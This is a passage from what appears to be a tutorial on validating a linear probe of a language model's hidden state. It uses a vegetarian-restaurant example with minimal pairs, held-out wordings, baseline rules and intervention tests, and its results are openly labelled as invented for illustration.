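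The test uses 100 new scenes. Each comes in two versions that form a minimal pair, with the names swapped. The engineer writes each version in four wordings that never occurred in training, for a total of 800 texts. Two of the wordings mention the vegetarian restaurant first, and two mention it second, as in "Fish is all you get at Lotus, so vegetarians go to Maharani". The table compares invented results for the probe with two simple rules.

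| Measure | Probe | Always "yes" | "Yes" if Maharani comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new texts in the training wording | 98% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the held-out wordings | 92% | 50% | 50% |
| Same output for all four wordings of a version | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Both texts of a minimal pair right | 85% | 0% | 50% |
| All eight texts of a scene right | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The constant rule scores best on stability and the order rule scores best on the training wording, but neither gets a single scene completely right. The engineer has to hold out whole wordings, not just individual sentences, because a random split would have put the same sentence pattern in both halves of the data and made the order rule look perfect.

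The probe could still be reading something that the model never uses, like the unconnected number for grammatical voice. To check this, the engineer adds a question after each text, "Where should a vegetarian eat?", and changes the state that the probe reads at the end of the text. If z is that state, d is the state for the other text in the minimal pair, and w is the probe's list of weights, the new state is

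z′ = z + [(w · d − w · z) / (w · w)] w

This gives z′ the probe score of the other text and leaves everything at right angles to w alone.

| Change to the state | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Score from the other text in the minimal pair | names the other restaurant in 62% of cases |
| Score from a paraphrase | names the other restaurant in 2% of cases |
| Equally large movement in a random direction | names the other restaurant in 4% of cases |
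| Probe's direction deleted | accuracy falls from 95% to 74% |
| Random direction deleted | accuracy falls from 95% to 94% |

The results with random directions rule out the size of the change as the cause. The engineer also derived w from the truth labels alone, so training can't have selected it for its effect on the answer, which can happen in a search for an alignment map. The remaining 38% of cases are unsurprising because the model can still attend to earlier positions, where the original names are intact.

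From these results, the engineer could reasonably say that the model represents which restaurant is vegetarian and uses this to answer the question. The 30 scenes with at least one error limit the claim, and the engineer should check whether the errors cluster in one wording. The results don't show that the same direction would work for two bakeries, or for a text that says Maharani stopped serving vegetarian food last year. Each of those cases needs its own paraphrases and minimal pairs.
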